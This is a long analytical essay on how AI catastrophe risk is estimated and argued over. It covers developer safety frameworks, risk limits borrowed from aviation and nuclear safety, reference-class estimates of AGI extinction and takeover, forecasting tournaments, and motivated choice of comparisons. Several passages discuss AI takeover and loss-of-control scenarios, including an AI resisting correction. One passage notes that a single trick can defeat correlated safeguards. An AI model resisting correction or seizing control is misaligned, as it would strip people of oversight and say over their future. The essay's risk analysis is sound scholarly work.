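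The new policy still covers absolute risk. Anthropic says it will publish regular reports on the risk that remains after its protections, and will acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is limited. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the report must describe how rivals' models compare and what Anthropic has done to press for regulation, and both the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve it. These rules make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they don't commit Anthropic to pausing if rivals go ahead with weak protections.

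Comparisons with rivals can also improve safety. Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case that those models are safe. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make such a case itself.

OpenAI attaches conditions to its own clause. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce any adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one, because a company could cut its safeguards heavily and still be slightly more protective than a very careless competitor. Confirming that the situation had changed would also be difficult,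 because companies keep many of their safeguards secret.

OpenAI may change the clause. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. The same day, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

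### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear safety

Absolute limits avoid the problem of moving baselines, and other industries use them. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

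In many industries, a risk between two such limits must be as low as reasonably practicable. Companies have to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that rule, a company can't defend an avoidable danger just by pointing to a larger one that people accept.

Regulators often base their limits on risks that people already accept. Koessler and colleagues found that some regulators had considered the risks of everyday activities like driving, and that most seemed to have copied their limits from another industry or country. Few had systematically analyzed costs and benefits. But accepted risks vary widely. American roads kill about 1.2 per 10,000 people a year, which is above the level that British regulators call unacceptable for a nuclear plant. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, acceptable frequencies range from 1 in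 a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference. Anyone who borrows a limit for AI therefore has to choose a reference class, and that choice can matter more than any evidence about AI.

A borrowed limit also needs a matching unit of exposure. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each used it for an hour a week, the total would be about 42 billion hours a year. A limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would then allow 42 catastrophes a year. The aviation limit is strict because it applies to far fewer hours and because a single plane crash can kill only a limited number of people.

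How much risk a limit allows also depends on what it covers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the overall level about the same. A company that applied the combined limit to each danger separately would allow about three times as much risk. An AI company has to decide whether a limit covers one kind of attack or everything the model might contribute to, what period it covers, and whether it includes indirect effects such as lost jobs.

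Applying this standard also requires estimating the risk well enough to tell whether it is below the limit. Showing from experience alone that catastrophes happen less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without one. If ChatGPT's users each spent an hour a week on it, they could reach that total in four weeks, but only after its release, when a catastrophe might already have happened.

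Aircraft engineers get around this by combining the known failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The safeguards on an AI model may not be independent. If one trick defeats both a model's training to refuse and the filter that checks its answers, the combined failure rate could be as high as that of either safeguard alone. With the failure rates in the aircraft example, that would be 100,000 times higher than the rate calculated by assuming independence. Attackers also look for such tricks and share them, so a failure rate measured last month may be out of date.

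Besides using probabilities, aviation requires an aircraft's design to guarantee that it can survive any single failure, however unlikely, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). This rule may be easier to apply to AI than a numerical limit because a company wouldn't need to know how often each safeguard fails. The company could require that no single broken safeguard can lead to a catastrophe, and test this by switching safeguards off one at a time.

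The size of the benefits has to be comparable too. Shipping regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of deaths to benefits and used company revenue to estimate the benefits. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific advances. It also wouldn't show whether the people who bear the risks receive the benefits.

Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits indirectly. A company would state how much harm it is willing to risk, work out which capabilities could push the risk above that level without better safeguards, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. Testing is easier than estimating risk, and critics can check the tests against the stated limit. The main weakness is that a company could produce a low risk estimate to justify the capabilities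 it wants to release.

In early 2025, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, no AI developer had explicitly stated how much risk it would tolerate. In aviation, a public regulator sets the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set one for AI and calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates. For some uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, it finds no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one.

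## Which precedents bear on an AI catastrophe?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so we can't estimate the risk from a direct record. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) is the fullest attempt to estimate it from precedents. It covers superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would outperform people across a wide range of tasks.

Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for the arrival of such an AI and estimated the base rate of extinction in each, or of the closest outcome with any data. Freitas-Groff averaged several estimates within each class, giving less weight to those that seemed implausible or repetitive. These figures are for a 50-year period.

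| Class | Outcome | Range of estimates | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | Other species die out | 0 to 67% | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Humans die out | 0.61 to 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Product defects | A product has a serious defect | Near 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Known extinction threats | Humans die out | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The product figure averages rates as different as the share of car models that manufacturers recall (58.5 percent) and the chance of dying from unsafe meat (about 1 in 5 billion), and is not an estimate of extinction risk. Freitas-Groff kept the class because any serious defect in a superhuman AI might be catastrophic, but considers it one of the least informative. A fifth class, AI systems to date, gives 0.07 percent and is weaker still, because it extrapolates from at most a few dozen fatal incidents.

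The low figure for known threats comes from asteroids, exploding stars, engineered diseases and other dangers that scientists can estimate at least partly from data. Freitas-Groff thinks this figure is probably too low for AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, while an AI pursuing a goal might be more thorough. But the figure could be too high, since there is much better evidence that asteroids can cause extinction than that AI can.

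The estimated chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Freitas-Groff calls the work "a rough, non-academic exercise" full of judgement calls, and offers the numbers as a starting point for readers to adjust. The document also reports the 50-year average for new species inconsistently, as 6.69 percent in one place and 8.24 percent in another.

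The estimates for AI taking control of resources that people now hold range from 5 to 60 percent, much higher than those for extinction. Humans have never gone extinct, but humans, companies and governments have all captured a large share of the world's resources. An AI could leave people alive and still deprive them of any say over their future, so a low estimate for extinction doesn't cover everything people mean by an AI catastrophe.

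### How counting changes the estimate

Humanity has survived every invention so far, but turning that record into a probability requires deciding how many inventions were a real test. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior, meaning a description of what to believe before seeing any cases. This one, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), allows for every extinction rate from 0 to 100 percent and has an average of 50 percent. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

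0.5 / (n + 1)

Freitas-Groff publishes three estimates, and the formula shows how many cases each one assumes.

| What Freitas-Groff counts | Cases | Estimate | Rate that would give so clean a record 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies, scaled by the share of emerging ones that seem threatening | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Single threatening inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |

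Every row uses the same history, but the estimates vary tenfold. Counting individual inventions makes sense if each one posed a separate risk of catastrophe. But surviving a slightly better bomb is little evidence about the danger of a technology that works in a completely different way, so counting categories of invention seems a better guide to something as new as AGI.

With so few categories, though, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely would give 9.1 percent from nine categories instead of 5.0. Surviving nine categories also rules out little, as the last column shows. If each category had carried a 40 percent risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1 in 100 chance of surviving all nine.

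Freitas-Groff counted an invention as threatening if someone could construct a story in which it led to something like extinction, but people living at the time might have drawn up a very different list. Anyone who makes the count is also bound to find no extinctions, because an extinction would have left nobody to count. Freitas-Groff raises this problem for natural hazards such as asteroids, and it applies to old inventions too.

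The choice of which cases to count matters even more for species. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average for a great ape is therefore 50 percent divided by 8, or about 6 percent. Across some 450 species of primate, it is 0.1 percent. People disagree about whether AGI is more like a typical primate or like humans, who took over the planet, and we can't resolve that disagreement by taking an average. Freitas-Groff points out that humans are also probably the most intelligent of these species, which is a reason to take the human case more seriously than the others.

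The estimate also depends on how fast an AI would act. Humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so an AI that worked at the same pace would do almost nothing in 50 years. If we measure time by computation, AI could get through the equivalent of all human history in that period. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both possibilities. How suddenly humans arrived also seems to have mattered. In the Americas and Australia, where humans came from elsewhere, 62 to 80 percent of megafauna died out, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia.

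The same data can also lead to almost opposite conclusions about whether a particular AI company will cause a disaster and whether the industry will. Only 0.03 percent of AI companies founded since 1982 had a reported "critical" incident, which is serious but far short of extinction. If all those companies independently repeated their histories, the chance of at least one such incident would be over 99 percent.

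### Reference class tennis

With so much choice, people can keep answering each other's precedents with their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, calls this "reference class tennis". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes a game with three players.

The economist Robin Hanson compared AI with earlier jumps in growth. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15. He extrapolated to a new era in which the economy would double every week or two. A commenter called taw grouped belief in runaway AI with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always been wrong. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to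 go on much as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their precedent, but that doesn't help in choosing between the precedents now.

Yudkowsky also denies that research on forecasting supports comparisons like these. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did. Predicting from their past essays works because each new essay differs from the earlier ones no more than those differed from each other. The origin of life, the invention of farming and self-improving AI do not resemble each other in this way. Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes and accept that the predictions will be weak and vague.

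Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is about people who say "outside view" to end an argument. If they chose a reference class because they already believed the conclusion, the label hides their reasoning and makes it look like data. Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He also asked for the track record of the abstractions Yudkowsky relied on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

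This is a fair challenge, because reasoning about causes also has no record of success with superhuman AI. Yudkowsky is right that the experiments on essays don't support a comparison with farming, but they don't support his alternative either. His most useful suggestion is to drop the labels, list the bare events that each side treats as evidence, and ask how much they show about the future event.

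Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, proposed that people stop saying "outside view." He had heard the phrase used for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded weird. His rough impression was that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other uses benefited from the good reputation that reference classes had earned in experiments. Kokotajlo doesn't object to any of these methods, but he wants people to name the one they are using so that others can ask whether it suits the problem.

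In the discussion that followed, one person said they had rarely found the phrase confusing, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" might be enough. Yudkowsky expected that people would just call everything "reference class forecasting" instead. He suggested treating a comparison as only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other.

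That test would rule out classing AGI as a great ape. It's less useful for a class whose members already have little in common, such as threatening inventions. AI may fit that class as well as any other member does, but a class that broad is a poor basis for prediction.

Freitas-Groff accepts that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large" but doesn't find the objection very damaging. A reference class can start a discussion without settling it, and some classes are more plausible than others. Collecting many of them also shows what someone has to believe to reach a given risk estimate. The fate of the megafauna is the only precedent that gives a risk of extinction well above even odds, so anyone who puts the risk at 60 percent on the basis of precedent alone is relying on that precedent, and critics can focus their questions on it.

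The defence works better for comparing arguments than for estimating a probability. New species and AGI could plausibly cause harm through the same mechanism, in which a more capable newcomer takes resources without regard for those already there, but humans are the only clear example. Known extinction threats involve the right outcome, but most would cause it through a different mechanism. Product defects provide plenty of data, but about a different outcome. Some of these classes are better than others, as Freitas-Groff argues, but none does well on mechanism, outcome and data together.

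### Should such probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. They say a forecaster might persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, deduction from a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record, but argue that all three fail for extinction through AI.

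In their view, how often events like animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents have happened doesn't show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory to use instead, as there is for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. An AI catastrophe would depend on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

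Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from AI incidents without such a model, and the estimates depended on which kind of statistical curve was fitted to the deaths so far. The yearly chance of an AI killing eight billion people was zero with one kind of curve and as high as 1 in 10,000 with another, which allows for rare and enormous events. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data.

The remaining option is personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record with ordinary events is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare ones. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart confidently with one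 common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

Those huge numbers depend on scoring the rare events together with everything else. Suppose we look only at forecasts of 1 percent or less, and the second forecaster gives 1 percent to 1,600 events whose true chances average half a percent. If the forecasts were right, we would expect 16 of the events to happen, and chance would produce 8 or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. With the true chances, we would expect about 8. We can therefore detect overestimates of rare events when we have many of them to check. We will never have a record of 1,600 possible extinctions, so the objection still holds for AI.

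Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect that estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They suspect forecasters might underestimate the risk too, but find the reasons for that less persuasive. They also think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom.

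Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about policy rests on legitimacy as well as accuracy. A democratic government that imposes burdens on people owes them a justification they can examine. If it banned the release of open AI models, for instance, it would have to explain to the companies and users harmed by the ban why they should trust a particular estimate of extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

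A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary. The reader suggested that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. This reply seems right. The two ends of Freitas-Groff's range differ by a factor of about 1,700, so no single number from it could justify an expensive policy, but a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about where in the range the true risk lies.

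Even an accurate probability might not help much. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply it. Similarly, a government that knew the exact chance of an AI catastrophe would still need to know whether to prepare for an engineered disease, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

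### A normal technology or a new kind of agent

Much of the disagreement about precedents is over whether AI is more like electricity or a new species. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic new policies, and that its effects on the economy and society will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

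Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that after someone invents a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to change how they work, and each step takes time. They call this their median expectation but don't attach probabilities to it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI would spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that the idea of superintelligence makes little sense. It also denies that controlling an AI would keep people safe without alignment, which means getting the AI's goals to match what its developers intend.

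| | Normal technology | New kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closest precedents | Electricity, the internet | Humans among other species |
| Decisive features | Slow adoption and continued human control | Greater ability than humans, and goals of its own |
| How progress turns into risk | Gradually, as people put AI to use | Possibly fast, once AI can act without people |
| Priority | Learning more and making society resilient | Making sure the AI's goals are safe |

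Each view is based on real features of AI, and evidence for one isn't always evidence against the other. Hospitals might take 20 years to adopt AI, while a single laboratory system might become dangerous in a month. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect employment to change gradually, but a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will lose control of a system.

*AI is not normal technology* divides the question similarly. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But it asks whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology has, and treats biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also says some of their predictions about AI's forecasting and persuasion abilities have failed or soon will.

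Choosing between these views changes Freitas-Groff's averages very little, since the mean for new species is only 1.7 times the mean for threatening inventions. How one counts within a class makes a far bigger difference, about tenfold for inventions and 450-fold for the megafauna. Two people who both compare AI to a new species may therefore differ more in their estimates than two people who choose different classes.

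### Experts and superforecasters

People who estimate the probability of extinction rarely base their estimates on a single reference class. According to Harford, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Forecasting tournaments can at least show how much informed people disagree and whether discussion narrows the disagreement.

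The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Over several months, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade each other, with money offered for doing so.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

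The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times their lower one. Few people in either group changed their minds. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. If so, more facts about AI may not bring the groups together.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports newer estimates in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). A panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. On a similar question, the median forecasts of four leading AI models were 6 and 12.3 percent. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction, so these figures don't show that experts have become more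 worried since 2022.

The AI models also forecast smaller disasters, which Harford considers an advantage of the approach. We can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. This works for asteroids because the same process produces small impacts and large ones. It may also work for AI-assisted cyberattacks, if severe attacks are much like mild ones on a larger scale. It's less likely to work for a loss of control, if the danger appears only once an AI is capable enough to resist correction.

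### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

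| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
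| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd expected more progress than most forecasters on both tests, so typical forecasts missed by even more. But he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet. That fits the view of AI as a normal technology, while critics of that view stress the rapid gains in ability.

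Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7 percent. However, they underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points.

The misses are also less independent than a list of them suggests. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. His early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who expected a return to the slower trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and length of tasks all at once, so several failed forecasts may reflect one mistake. (That mistake was itself about a reference class, since it turned on which years of progress to extrapolate from.)

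The scoring weakens one argument for trusting superforecasters, since AI experts have predicted AI progress more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who puts any stock in estimates of AI risk should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters have outperformed specialists in past research.

But someone can forecast AI progress well without forecasting harm well. The chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster puts these at 20 and 2 percent, for an overall estimate of 0.4 percent, and an AI expert puts them at 60 and 5 percent, for an overall estimate of 3 percent. If powerful AI then arrives, the superforecaster was more wrong about progress, and the two should raise their overall estimates to 2 and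 5 percent. Its arrival doesn't show which of them better estimated the chance that powerful AI leads to catastrophe.

Faster progress could also raise or lower the second number, because it might leave less time to make AI safe or might produce AI that is good at safety research. The four AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also forecast the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that AI would improve faster over the following six months than they had predicted. Their forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47 percent to about 0.67 percent. That increase is far too small to close the gaps between human forecasters.

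Predicting what AI will be able to do may also take different skills from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed predictions about 2026 that Kokotajlo had published years earlier. The technical predictions held up well, including that chatbots would turn into agents, but the predictions about politics and culture mostly didn't. Whether powerful AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and companies respond, so someone who was right about chatbots may have no special insight into the risk.

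The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on conventional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how far that success carries over to less conventional questions, including conditional ones such as "If someone builds superhuman AI, will it cause a catastrophe?"

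## How do people pick comparisons that suit their conclusions?

Yudkowsky complained that people choose a reference class because they already believe the conclusion. A company's lawyer may do this deliberately, presenting only the most flattering of several reasonable comparisons. A researcher who hopes a product is safe may choose the same comparison without noticing that the hope affected the choice, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A convenient comparison can also be innocent, because two people with nothing at stake may disagree about which similarities matter.

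The lawyer, the researcher and someone who honestly thinks cars are the right comparison could all say, for instance, that a chatbot harms fewer people than cars do. They differ in what they would have done if the figures had shown the opposite. The lawyer would have looked for another comparison, knowing that the first one hurt the case. The researcher would also have looked for another, but would have sincerely believed that the first was flawed. The third person would have reported the bad result.

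### Philip Morris and the biscuits

In 1996 the tobacco company Philip Morris ran newspaper advertisements across Europe to persuade people that second-hand smoke was a minor risk. The Italian version, *Il fumo indiretto*, included a table of relative risks. A relative risk of 1.5 means that exposed people develop a disease 1.5 times as often as unexposed people. These are the rows that showed an increased risk.

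| Exposure | Relative risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diet very high in saturated fat | 6.14 | Lung cancer |
| Non-vegetarian diet | 3.08 | Heart disease |
| Frequent cooking with rapeseed oil | 2.80 | Lung cancer |
| One or two glasses of whole milk a day | 1.62 | Lung cancer |
| One biscuit a day | 1.49 | Heart disease |
| Chlorinated drinking water | 1.38 | Rectal cancer |
| Frequent use of pepper | 1.30 | Death |
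| Second-hand smoke | 1.19 | Lung cancer |

Philip Morris argued that nobody campaigns against eating a biscuit a day, so there was no solid case for a campaign against second-hand smoke either.

One problem with the table is that its outcomes differ. It also counts only one harm of second-hand smoke, lung cancer, as The Herald's *Smoking out the real risk factor* pointed out. Leaving out an outcome can hide most of the harm. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 non-smokers die of lung cancer each year and 200 die of heart disease. A 19 percent increase in lung cancer deaths would add about 2 a year, while the same percentage increase in heart disease deaths would add 38.

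That objection doesn't apply to the rows for milk, oil and saturated fat, which also concern lung cancer, but the evidence for those rows is weaker. The figure for smoke came from a review of many studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency, whereas the advertisement cites a single study for each food. There are so many studies of diet that anyone could find a few with results above 1.19. People who eat a lot of fat may also differ from other people in ways that affect their risk of cancer, a weakness shared by the comparison between technology and potatoes. Second-hand smoke has a much more plausible mechanism, since it is largely the same smoke that harms smokers, and Philip Morris acknowledged in the advertisement that smoking was a risk factor for some diseases.

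The company also didn't apply its own rule consistently. In the small print, it quoted the US National Cancer Institute as saying that relative risks below 2 are small and usually hard to interpret. That caution is reasonable and applies to 1.19, but three of the dietary figures are well above 2, so the rule gives no reason to dismiss them.

Philip Morris could have made a better argument from absolute risk, which is the right figure to start from, though the number of people exposed would still matter. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, criticised a book that denied any hazard from second-hand smoke, but granted that the absolute risk was small. The lung cancer risk was about the same as that from smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day.

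French biscuit makers sued over the advertisements. Dejevsky reports in *Smoking ads take the biscuit* that the judge banned the advertisements and awarded the biscuit makers one franc in damages. The biscuit makers were defending their own product, so we can learn little about second-hand smoke from the ruling.

Internal documents that became public after a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota show that the tobacco industry tried to trivialise second-hand smoke by linking it to other low-dose exposures. We can therefore be fairly confident that the industry chose the comparison deliberately. Outsiders seldom have such evidence of a company's motives.

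### Reasoning towards a wanted answer

People can also reach a convenient answer without meaning to mislead. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the research, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. So they search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and don't realise that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different answer. If she is right, people can often find a reference class that justifies the conclusion they want, because most cases belong to several respectable classes.

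In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men's ratings did not differ in this way. The men presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine beforehand, so the women who consumed a lot probably doubted the article because they would be at risk if it were true.

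In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people check bad news more carefully than good news. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told people that a saliva test would detect a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that the test strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. People for whom green meant good news waited longer before accepting the result.

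This could also have an innocent explanation. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so it makes sense for them to double-check a surprising bad result. Kunda raises the same objection to two earlier studies, in which people who received a bad diagnosis rated the test as less accurate. The caffeine experiment is stronger evidence of motivation because the men provide a comparison group.

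A 1979 experiment shows how people use technical objections selectively. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with different methods, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. People criticised the study they disagreed with more harshly, often for faults such as a small sample or missing controls, and ended up with more extreme views. But after reading only one study, and before seeing a list of criticisms, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion. They seem to have needed objections in order to resist the evidence. In public arguments about AI, people can easily find an objection to any reference class.

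### Using a base rate when it helps

Motivation can also affect whether people use a base rate at all. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. The witness identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time, and 15 percent of the city's cabs are green. In 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report a green cab 12 times and wrongly report one 17 times, so the chance that the cab was green is 12 in 29, or about 41 percent. People typically ignore the share of green cabs and rely on the witness.

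In a 1987 study by Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope, people did use the base rate when they had to answer as if they were the green cab company's lawyer, giving much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Kunda points out that the study doesn't show whether people used the base rate only when it helped their side. Playing a lawyer might just have made them think harder. The instructions also told them whose side to take, so the experiment may be better evidence of deliberate advocacy than of bias that people don't notice.

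William Klein and Kunda found that people can also change their view of what they are comparing against. Their participants saw someone get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected to compete against him, and others expected to be his partner. The future opponents rated the average student as better at the task than the future partners did, which made his score less impressive. But even the opponents judged him better than average, so the evidence limited how much their wishes affected their judgment.

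Pay disputes provide a more direct test, because negotiators have to say which places are comparable with their own. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable with theirs for contract negotiations. Chen and Krakovsky, in *Why a Good Deal Can Seem Unfair*, report that the unions tended to list districts with higher salaries than their own, and the boards districts with lower ones. Salaries on the two sides' lists differed by an average of $711 a year, or 2.4 percent of the average salary, at a time when the average raise was less than 5 percent.

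Strikes were more likely when the gap between the lists was wider. Chen and Krakovsky add that strikes were more common where the surrounding districts varied more. This may be because more choice let each side find a more favourable comparison.

This study involved people with real stakes choosing real comparison groups, but they weren't randomly assigned to lead unions or school boards, so the two groups may have known about different districts. We also can't tell from their answers whether the presidents believed their lists were fair or were preparing to bargain. The laboratory experiments have better controls but test something slightly different. Together, the study and the experiments make it likely that people's wishes affect which reference class they choose, but they don't show how large the effect is in arguments about AI.

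### Twenty-nine answers from one data set

Honest experts can reach very different results even with the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 men in the top divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain, and their encounters with 3,147 referees.

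The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median answer was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are 31 percent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine didn't. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as the player's position. The analysts' earlier beliefs, their expertise and other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work didn't readily explain the spread.

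So disagreement is weak evidence of bad faith. But someone with a stake in the conclusion could have picked almost any of these answers and defended it with a competent analysis.

Silberzahn and colleagues had also already chosen the question, the outcome and the players, which settled much of what people argue about when they compare harms. Someone comparing a chatbot's dangers with those of something else has to make these choices too, and might consider three options for each.

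| Choice | Possible options |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths, new psychotic disorders, inadequate replies |
| Unit of exposure | Users, hours, messages |
| Population | All users, teenagers, people with a history of mental illness |
| Period | The past month, the past year, since launch |
| Comparator | Non-users, users of search engines, users of an earlier version |

Five choices with three options each give 243 possible comparisons. Some would be silly and many would lack data, but if only a tenth were usable, about 24 would remain.

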